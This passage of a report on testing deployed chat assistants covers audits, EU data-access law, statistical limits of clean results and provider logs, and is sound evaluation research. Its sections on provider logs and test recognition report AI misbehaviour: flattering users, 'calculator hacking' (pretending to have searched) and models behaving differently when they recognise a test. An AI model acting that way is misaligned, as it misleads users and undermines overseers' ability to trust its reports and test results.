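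Another option is to publish a random half of the items and compare the two halves later. Suppose the invented team publishes 40 of its 80 items after six waves, then runs six more waves once a new model has come out. It can reliably detect an extra gain on the published half only if that gain is about 10 points or more. The assistant already passes 90% of the time, so 10 points is also the largest gain possible. With harder items that the assistant passes half the time, the smallest gain the team could reliably detect would be about 12 points, but the score could rise by 50 points. A team using this check should therefore choose difficult items from the start.

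### Obstacles for outside testers

Wang and colleagues describe audits of chat apps as brittle and hard to reproduce. A company's terms of service may add to the problem by restricting browser automation, even for research. Wang and colleagues released their collection tool with advice to limit the request rate and comply with the terms and the law. Before starting, a team should read the terms for every surface and subscription plan it will test. It should also save a dated copy with each wave in case the provider revises them. If the terms forbid automation, the team can copy answers by hand or ask for written permission, though asking will alert the provider to the test.

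Account bans are most disruptive in tests of memory. A team can replace a fresh account quickly, but an account with four weeks of scripted sessions takes another four weeks to rebuild, and the product may have changed by then. A few spare accounts with the same history are therefore worth preparing.

Rate limits and cost restrict how many answers a team can collect. Metaxa and Engler report from preliminary work that a prompt needs 15 to 25 repeats for a reliable result. Using 20 repeats instead of 5 would increase the invented test from 14,400 answers to 57,600. At the Stanford audit's pace, each wave of 1,600 app answers would take more than 30 hours. Twenty repeats make sense for a claim about one prompt, such as whether the assistant refuses a particular question about abortion, but five are a reasonable compromise for an average over 80 items.

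Metaxa and Engler ask companies to offer cheaper access for research, and ask foundations and universities to build shared monitoring systems. Both would help, but researchers who rely on a discount would be less independent, since the company can withdraw it after a critical report, and a fault in a shared system would affect every study that used it.

### Protection for good-faith research

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) sets out two commitments for AI companies, one legal and one technical. Under the legal commitment, a company promises not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research under its disclosure policy, and waives any terms of use that would prohibit the work. Under the technical commitment, it promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, to hear appeals, and to reinstate accounts it has wrongly suspended.

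These commitments would matter most to small teams that can't afford a lawyer. A company's main objection is that a research script looks much like a rival's script for copying answers. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established good practice, so auditors would still be liable for careless or harmful conduct.

Researchers have reason to want more than a voluntary promise, because the company writes the disclosure policy and can change it. Metaxa and Engler expect some AI companies to take legal action against researchers, as some social media companies have, and want legislators to protect researchers by law.

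Under either version, the company has to know which account it is protecting in advance, and it might then serve that account differently. An appeal after a suspension avoids this, because the researchers can stay anonymous until they need help. A team that registers its accounts should also run some of the same items on unregistered ones, where the terms allow it.

### Data access under European law

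The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal claim to some data from the largest online platforms and search engines. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot on the list (Hajdari, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*).

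The Commission calls ChatGPT a hybrid service because it responds to prompts and can also search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that its 159.1 million EU search users are only part of its user base there. They say it is unclear how far the DSA's duties cover chat without search, but they see a case for treating such chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

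The designation gives researchers no claim on other companies' standalone chat apps, but researchers may have one on an assistant inside a service that the Commission has already designated. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports the Commission's view that large AI models can fall under the Act through such a service.

*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) distinguishes two routes to data under Article 40 of the Act. Article 40(12), in effect since 2023, covers data publicly accessible in a service's interface. Article 40(4), fully in effect since October 2025, covers non-public data, which researchers apply for through a national regulator. For ChatGPT, that regulator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.

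The meaning of "publicly accessible" is unclear for a chatbot, because ChatGPT writes each answer for one person, whereas a social network has public posts. If the phrase covers answers that anyone could get by asking, researchers could argue that OpenAI must let them collect those answers automatically. If it covers only material already on public view, Article 40(12) will add little to what the invented team can do now.

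Article 40(4) looks more useful. A vetted researcher might request the dates of model updates, old system prompts, or the share of users who got each model, which are all hard for outsiders to establish. But applicants must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks or the measures against them, and publish their results free of charge, according to the European Commission (2025). A study of election answers or suicide prevention could qualify, while a study of maths scores probably couldn't. Researchers also can't use a request to find out how the assistant would have answered a question last year if nobody asked it then.

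Brandstätter reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) that, in May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests for non-public data, but no researcher had yet received any. By September, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the research group AlgorithmWatch was using access to such data to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

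Researchers who rely on a platform's official data to reconstruct an earlier test may find much of it missing. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, saved every post that TikTok and Instagram recommended to two simulated-user accounts around elections in 2024 and 2025, more than 4,000 posts. Through the platforms' official research interfaces, they could retrieve only about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. For those posts, the interfaces supplied only 17% of the data fields that TikTok sends to a user's browser and 42% of those that Instagram sends.

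The Instagram figure reflects a rule that has since changed. Meta used to restrict full access to accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which excluded 49% of the posts. Its current minimum of 100 followers would exclude 2.5%. On TikTok, many of the missing posts may have gone offline, since only 77% were still up in early March 2025. Only 54% of political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others, so the surviving data is a skewed sample of what voters saw.

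The platforms' conditions also make re-scoring difficult. TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything no longer available, and Meta sends lists of posts to delete. Meta's limit of 1,000 queries a week is lower than the 1,200 answers the hypothetical team collects. If OpenAI adopted similar conditions, a team that relied on the company's data could lose its archive, so the team should also keep collecting its own answers.

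Regulators can challenge how platforms provide data to researchers. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million in a decision that criticised its data access. Marsh and Seiling report that X had offered researchers only the access that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month or more. Bekavac and Mayer want the law to go further and explicitly permit researchers to collect public data themselves, partly so they can check the data that platforms supply.

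### Matching endpoints and old versions

A provider could make app tests much easier by offering an API endpoint with the same system prompt, routing, filters and tools as the app, and a version number for each of them. Researchers could then collect answers without automating a browser and find out which layer caused a change, which Wang and colleagues say outsiders cannot do today.

The endpoint might not match the app. Bekavac and Mayer's comparison shows how far an official research interface can differ from what users see. A team would have to keep checking a sample of its items in the real app, though that is far less work than collecting every answer there. Even if the endpoint matched, the team would learn little about what returning users see unless the endpoint could load an account's memory.

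Rerunning a test on the same version would require access to old models. Even the lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues propose includes API access to several versions of a model. A company could give outside researchers similar access by keeping retired snapshots available for a few years, along with their system prompts and filter settings.

If the company kept old models running, it would have to reserve hardware for models that few people use, and models with known safety faults would remain available. Storing the model files and starting a model only on request would reduce both problems, but the search results from the time of the original test would still be missing.

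### Audits with inside access

An auditor inside the company can check things that no outside test can establish, such as whether the app and the API served the same weights. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit:

| Level | What the auditors do | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Test one system for weeks or a few months, relying heavily on the company's statements | $300,000–$600,000 |
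| 2 | Spend months on systems and company practices, and verify that the audited model is the deployed one | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Monitor the company for years, with full access to its models | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Verify continuously, in a way designed to catch deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

They call the costs loose estimates. Auditors have run pilots at level 1, but levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when the proposal appeared in January 2026. For comparison, the 2024 election study tested its models from outside for about $45,000.

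A level 1 audit would probably not settle the hypothetical team's question about the app, because the auditors might test a configuration that differs from the one users get. Brundage and colleagues call this error configuration drift. Auditors first check for it at level 2, partly by using statistical signatures to compare the audited model with the deployed one.

Audits go out of date as well. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that name the model version and safety settings they cover, and that lapse when something important changes. They acknowledge that the field has no agreed threshold for an important change. If every edit to a system prompt counted, a certificate might last only days, but under a looser rule, a certificate could stay valid after an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

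The auditor's independence is also a concern because the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues would ban fees that depend on the findings, bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company, and look for ways to pay auditors without relying on the companies they audit. Confidentiality is harder to fix because, although another auditor or an oversight body could repeat the work, the public might see only a redacted report without the answers needed for re-scoring.

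## What the results can and cannot show about deployed behaviour

If the invented team reads all 4,800 of its app answers and finds no dangerous medical advice, it can report that these answers contained none. The answers alone don't show that the app rarely gives such advice or that it is safe. Those claims also depend on which questions the team asked, how many different ones there were, and whether the assistant behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

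### From one answer to "the assistant is safe"

These are the claims a report might make, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- |
| This answer occurred | The saved page, with its time, account and settings |
| The app did this 10% of the time on these items in these weeks | Repeats of every item, one scoring rule and an error range |
| The app and the API differ | Answers to the same items from both at the same time, and a difference larger than chance |
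| The app's behaviour changed | Several waves before and after, and a pinned control that stayed steady |
| The provider caused the change | Checks on the accounts, facts, judge and procedure, and ideally a dated update or a reversal |
| Users in general meet this behaviour | Answers to a representative sample of users' own questions |
| The assistant is safe | An acceptable rate for each serious harm, and evidence that real use stays below it |

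Collecting more answers of the same kind doesn't justify a stronger claim, but a single saved answer is enough to disprove a claim that the app never says something.

In the app, Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5 was safer than ChatGPT-4o on measures of flattery and of escalating the conversation, but it still flattered the user nearly once per reply. Its escalation score averaged 0.28 per reply, with a standard deviation of 0.44 between conversations, so a few conversations were much worse than average. Whether the model was safe enough depends on how much of this behaviour people are willing to accept.

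### What zero failures in 4,800 answers means

If an assistant fails at a rate p and its answers are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the side effects of medical treatments, recommends it for samples larger than 30. If none of 4,800 answers fails, the upper bound is 3/4,800, or about 0.06%.

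But the invented team asked only 80 different questions, 60 times each in the app. If a few questions always led to a failure and the rest never did, 60 answers to the same question would provide no more information than one. The bound would then be 3/80, or 3.75%, which is 60 times the bound for 4,800 independent answers.

The lower figure applies to the average over those 80 exact questions. To make a claim about questions of that kind in general, the team needs the higher figure and must have drawn the 80 at random from a larger pool. Neither bound covers other kinds of question.

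Pooling the weeks also assumes that the app stayed the same. If an update arrived after week 6, only 2,400 answers came from the new version, and the bound for the 80 questions doubles to about 0.13%.

Kaplan makes the same objection to published tests of misaligned models. Some of these tests collect many replies to only eight questions. Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, but eight questions provide only eight independent units, however many replies the tests collect.

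Testing each prompt a few times can miss prompts that fail only occasionally, even if it estimates the overall failure rate well. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), researchers gave a Qwen model about 5,700 prompts, first 5 times each and then 150 times each. The share of unsafe answers hardly changed (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts with no failure in the first five attempts, 16% produced one in the longer run.

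With thousands of prompts, five repeats of each are therefore enough to estimate the average well, but not to identify all the prompts that can go wrong. With 60 repeats, the invented team has a 95% chance of catching a prompt that fails 5% of the time, but only a 6% chance of catching one that fails once in a thousand times.

A clean result can still be strong evidence about common failures. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from the security company APIsec's research lab, Kaur (2026) calculates how strong that evidence is. With 520 independent prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, which barely helps in deciding between the two lower rates.

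The calculation assumes independent trials, so the invented team must again choose whether to treat each answer or each question as a trial. If all 4,800 answers were independent, a clean result would be about 11 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%. If only the 80 questions were independent, it would be 1.04 times as likely.

For rare and serious harms, skilled attempts to cause a failure can be far more informative than additional ordinary questions. Kaur gives a hypothetical procedure that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails once, that is evidence the model is safe, about as strong as the evidence 4,400 clean answers to ordinary prompts would give for a harm rate of 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If the procedure succeeded equally often against safe and unsafe models, its result would not help a tester tell them apart. A report should therefore include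 how often an attack succeeds against a model known to be safe. Even a good attack doesn't show how often ordinary users encounter the harm.

### Test questions and real conversations

Users mistype, attach files, return to old conversations and ask about things no tester thought of. A provider can study this directly because it stores the conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers used stored conversations to predict how a new model would behave, then checked the predictions against its behaviour in real use.

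Researchers take a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about using a tool. After the new model's release, they grade real conversations with it in the same way. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

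When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times as common or as rare, the simulations predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual safety tests use prompts that caused trouble in the past. On the kinds of misbehaviour where the two methods could be compared, the simulations were right 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%. This is good evidence that a score on deliberately difficult prompts can be a poor guide to behaviour in ordinary use.

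Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall as the simulation. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation software and the live product. Even a company with its own logs can badly mispredict a product's behaviour if its test environment differs slightly from the live product.

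The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in ChatGPT than between that model and the next, so a test from one week is weak evidence about a model's whole time in the product. Edits to the system prompt and other adjustments during that time may explain some of the variation.

Outside researchers can try something similar with public conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. For three GPT-5 models, the failure rates in these replies were on average within about a factor of three of the real ones. An estimate of 10 failures per 100,000 replies could easily mean a true rate of 3 or 30, but that is precise enough to tell common failures from rare ones.

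The errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of failure linked to tool use or long tasks, both of which are scarce in WildChat. The researchers also ran the models through OpenAI's own safety software. Outsiders who send the same conversations through the API may get less accurate estimates, because their requests might not pass through the same filters.

### Provider logs and outside tests

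| What someone might want to know | From the provider's logs | From an outside test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What people ask | Yes, except in excluded conversations | Only from volunteers or public collections |
| Which version answered | Yes | Often only the label in the menu |
| How often a rare failure occurs | Yes, if the grader recognises it | Rarely, because the samples are too small |
| How rival assistants answer the same question | No | Yes |
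| How the assistant answers a question nobody has asked | Only by running a test | Yes, from the date of the test |

Logs also omit some conversations. OpenAI's study included only users who allow the company to use their conversations to improve its models, and it left out temporary chats, Enterprise accounts, API requests and conversations with attached files. Kirgis and colleagues ran their app tests in temporary chats, and the Stanford team used Enterprise accounts, so OpenAI's figures don't cover the kinds of session either team used to test ChatGPT. A disagreement between OpenAI's results and theirs wouldn't show that either side had made a mistake.

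Even very large samples can miss the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. If each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users had one conversation a week, such a failure would happen about 100 times a week.

Readers have to take much of OpenAI's evidence on trust. The company chose the kinds of misbehaviour, wrote the grading instructions, used its own model as the judge and published only overall rates. The judge also read the models' private reasoning, which outsiders can't obtain. OpenAI's account is more credible because it published the 21-fold error, but nobody outside the company can regrade the conversations. An outside team can publish every answer, and readers then mainly have to trust that it collected them properly.

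### When a model recognises a test

A model might behave better or worse because it recognises a test, and most current models can recognise tests fairly well. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than those companies' older ones.

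When Williams and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real ChatGPT conversations. It relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

Format matters for open models as well. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that when an experiment separated prompt format from context, the best open model's score fell to 0.62 and some models did no better than guessing.

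These experiments asked models to spot tests, so they don't show that a model would think about testing unprompted or change its answer. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test does affect behaviour. In some studies, models that mentioned a test in their reasoning refused more often and got inflated safety scores. In others, altering the internal signals associated with recognition changed how often models complied with harmful requests. OpenAI also reports that recognition has influenced the results of some alignment tests.

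Kaplan found no such effect. Across 30 questions about self-interest, harmful training changed answers to the most test-like questions as much as answers to the others. In another experiment, Kaplan placed 100 harmful exchanges before each question. The model then mentioned testing in its reasoning on 75% of the questions, but its answers on self-interest barely changed. However, both models were small. Nearly all the questions also looked like tests, so comparing the questions couldn't reveal an effect they all shared.

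A model that recognises a test may comply more or less often, depending on what it thinks the test is for. According to *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its ability than when it described a test of its limits. Testers therefore can't assume that recognising a test always makes a model look safer.

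Realistic sessions in the ordinary app make the assistant less likely to recognise a test, because they include the product's own instructions and the tester can write messages that don't look like exam questions. In OpenAI's simulations, which reused real users' messages, the rate of signs that the model recognised a test was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations. But a simulated user's history may be unusually tidy, and a request for something dangerous may look like a test in any setting.

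The invented team could check whether its sessions look like tests by mixing them with real conversations and asking a model to pick out the tests. The real conversations should come from the same assistant, because Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote a transcript affects how test-like it looks. If the judging model can't tell the two apart, the team has less reason to worry that the assistant recognised the tests. If it can, the team should rewrite the items that made the tests recognisable, though it still won't know whether recognition changed any answers.

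### The dispute over API testing

Researchers who test through the API can run large experiments cheaply, choose the settings, and study the model without the product's filters and hidden instructions. They can also repeat the test on the same snapshot for as long as the provider keeps it. An API test is the right one for developers who build on the API, provided it uses their own instructions and tools.

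Kirgis and colleagues argue that most people never use the API, so API results can't show what a chatbot does to its users. They consider their 28 app conversations better evidence on that question than a much larger automated test through the API would be. Wang and colleagues regard API results as useful evidence about the configuration tested, but not about the app unless someone has shown that API and app results agree.

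The objection is convincing for claims about an app, because a larger API sample reduces random error but doesn't reveal how the app differs from the API. If the assistant passes about 90% of the time, the invented team's 400 app answers in one wave give its score on those 80 questions to within about 3 points. The gap between an app and its API can be several times that size. For claims about a model's abilities or about differences between two snapshots, the API is the better choice, because the product's extra layers only interfere with the measurement.

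| Kind of test | What it can support | What it can't support alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| API snapshot | How a model answers with known settings, and whether two versions differ | What people get in the app |
| App, on the team's accounts | What the app gave accounts like these, and whether that changed | Why it changed, or what the average user gets |
| Simulated-user accounts | How a particular history affects the answers | How many users have such a history |
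| Field evaluation | How answers to the researchers' questions vary between real accounts | How often people ask such questions |
| Provider's logs | How often known failures occur in the conversations included | How rival products compare |

Field evaluations come closer to ordinary use than the other outside methods, but *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* acknowledges that they don't fully reproduce it. Participants use real accounts, but they paste in questions they wouldn't necessarily have asked.

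### How to judge a published report

A reader can check most reports with a few questions:

- Does the report name the surface, subscription plan, settings, model label and dates?
- Is the headline about the same surface as the test, or does it turn an API result into a claim about an app?
- How many different questions did the team ask, and does the error range treat them, and not the individual answers, as the independent units?
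- How much did the scores vary when the team tested an unchanged system twice?
- If the report found no failures or no difference, how high a failure rate or how large a difference could it have missed?
- If it claims that behaviour changed, did a pinned control stay steady, and did the same version of the judge score every answer?
- Where did the questions come from, and would a real user write them that way?
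- Can outsiders read and rescore the answers?
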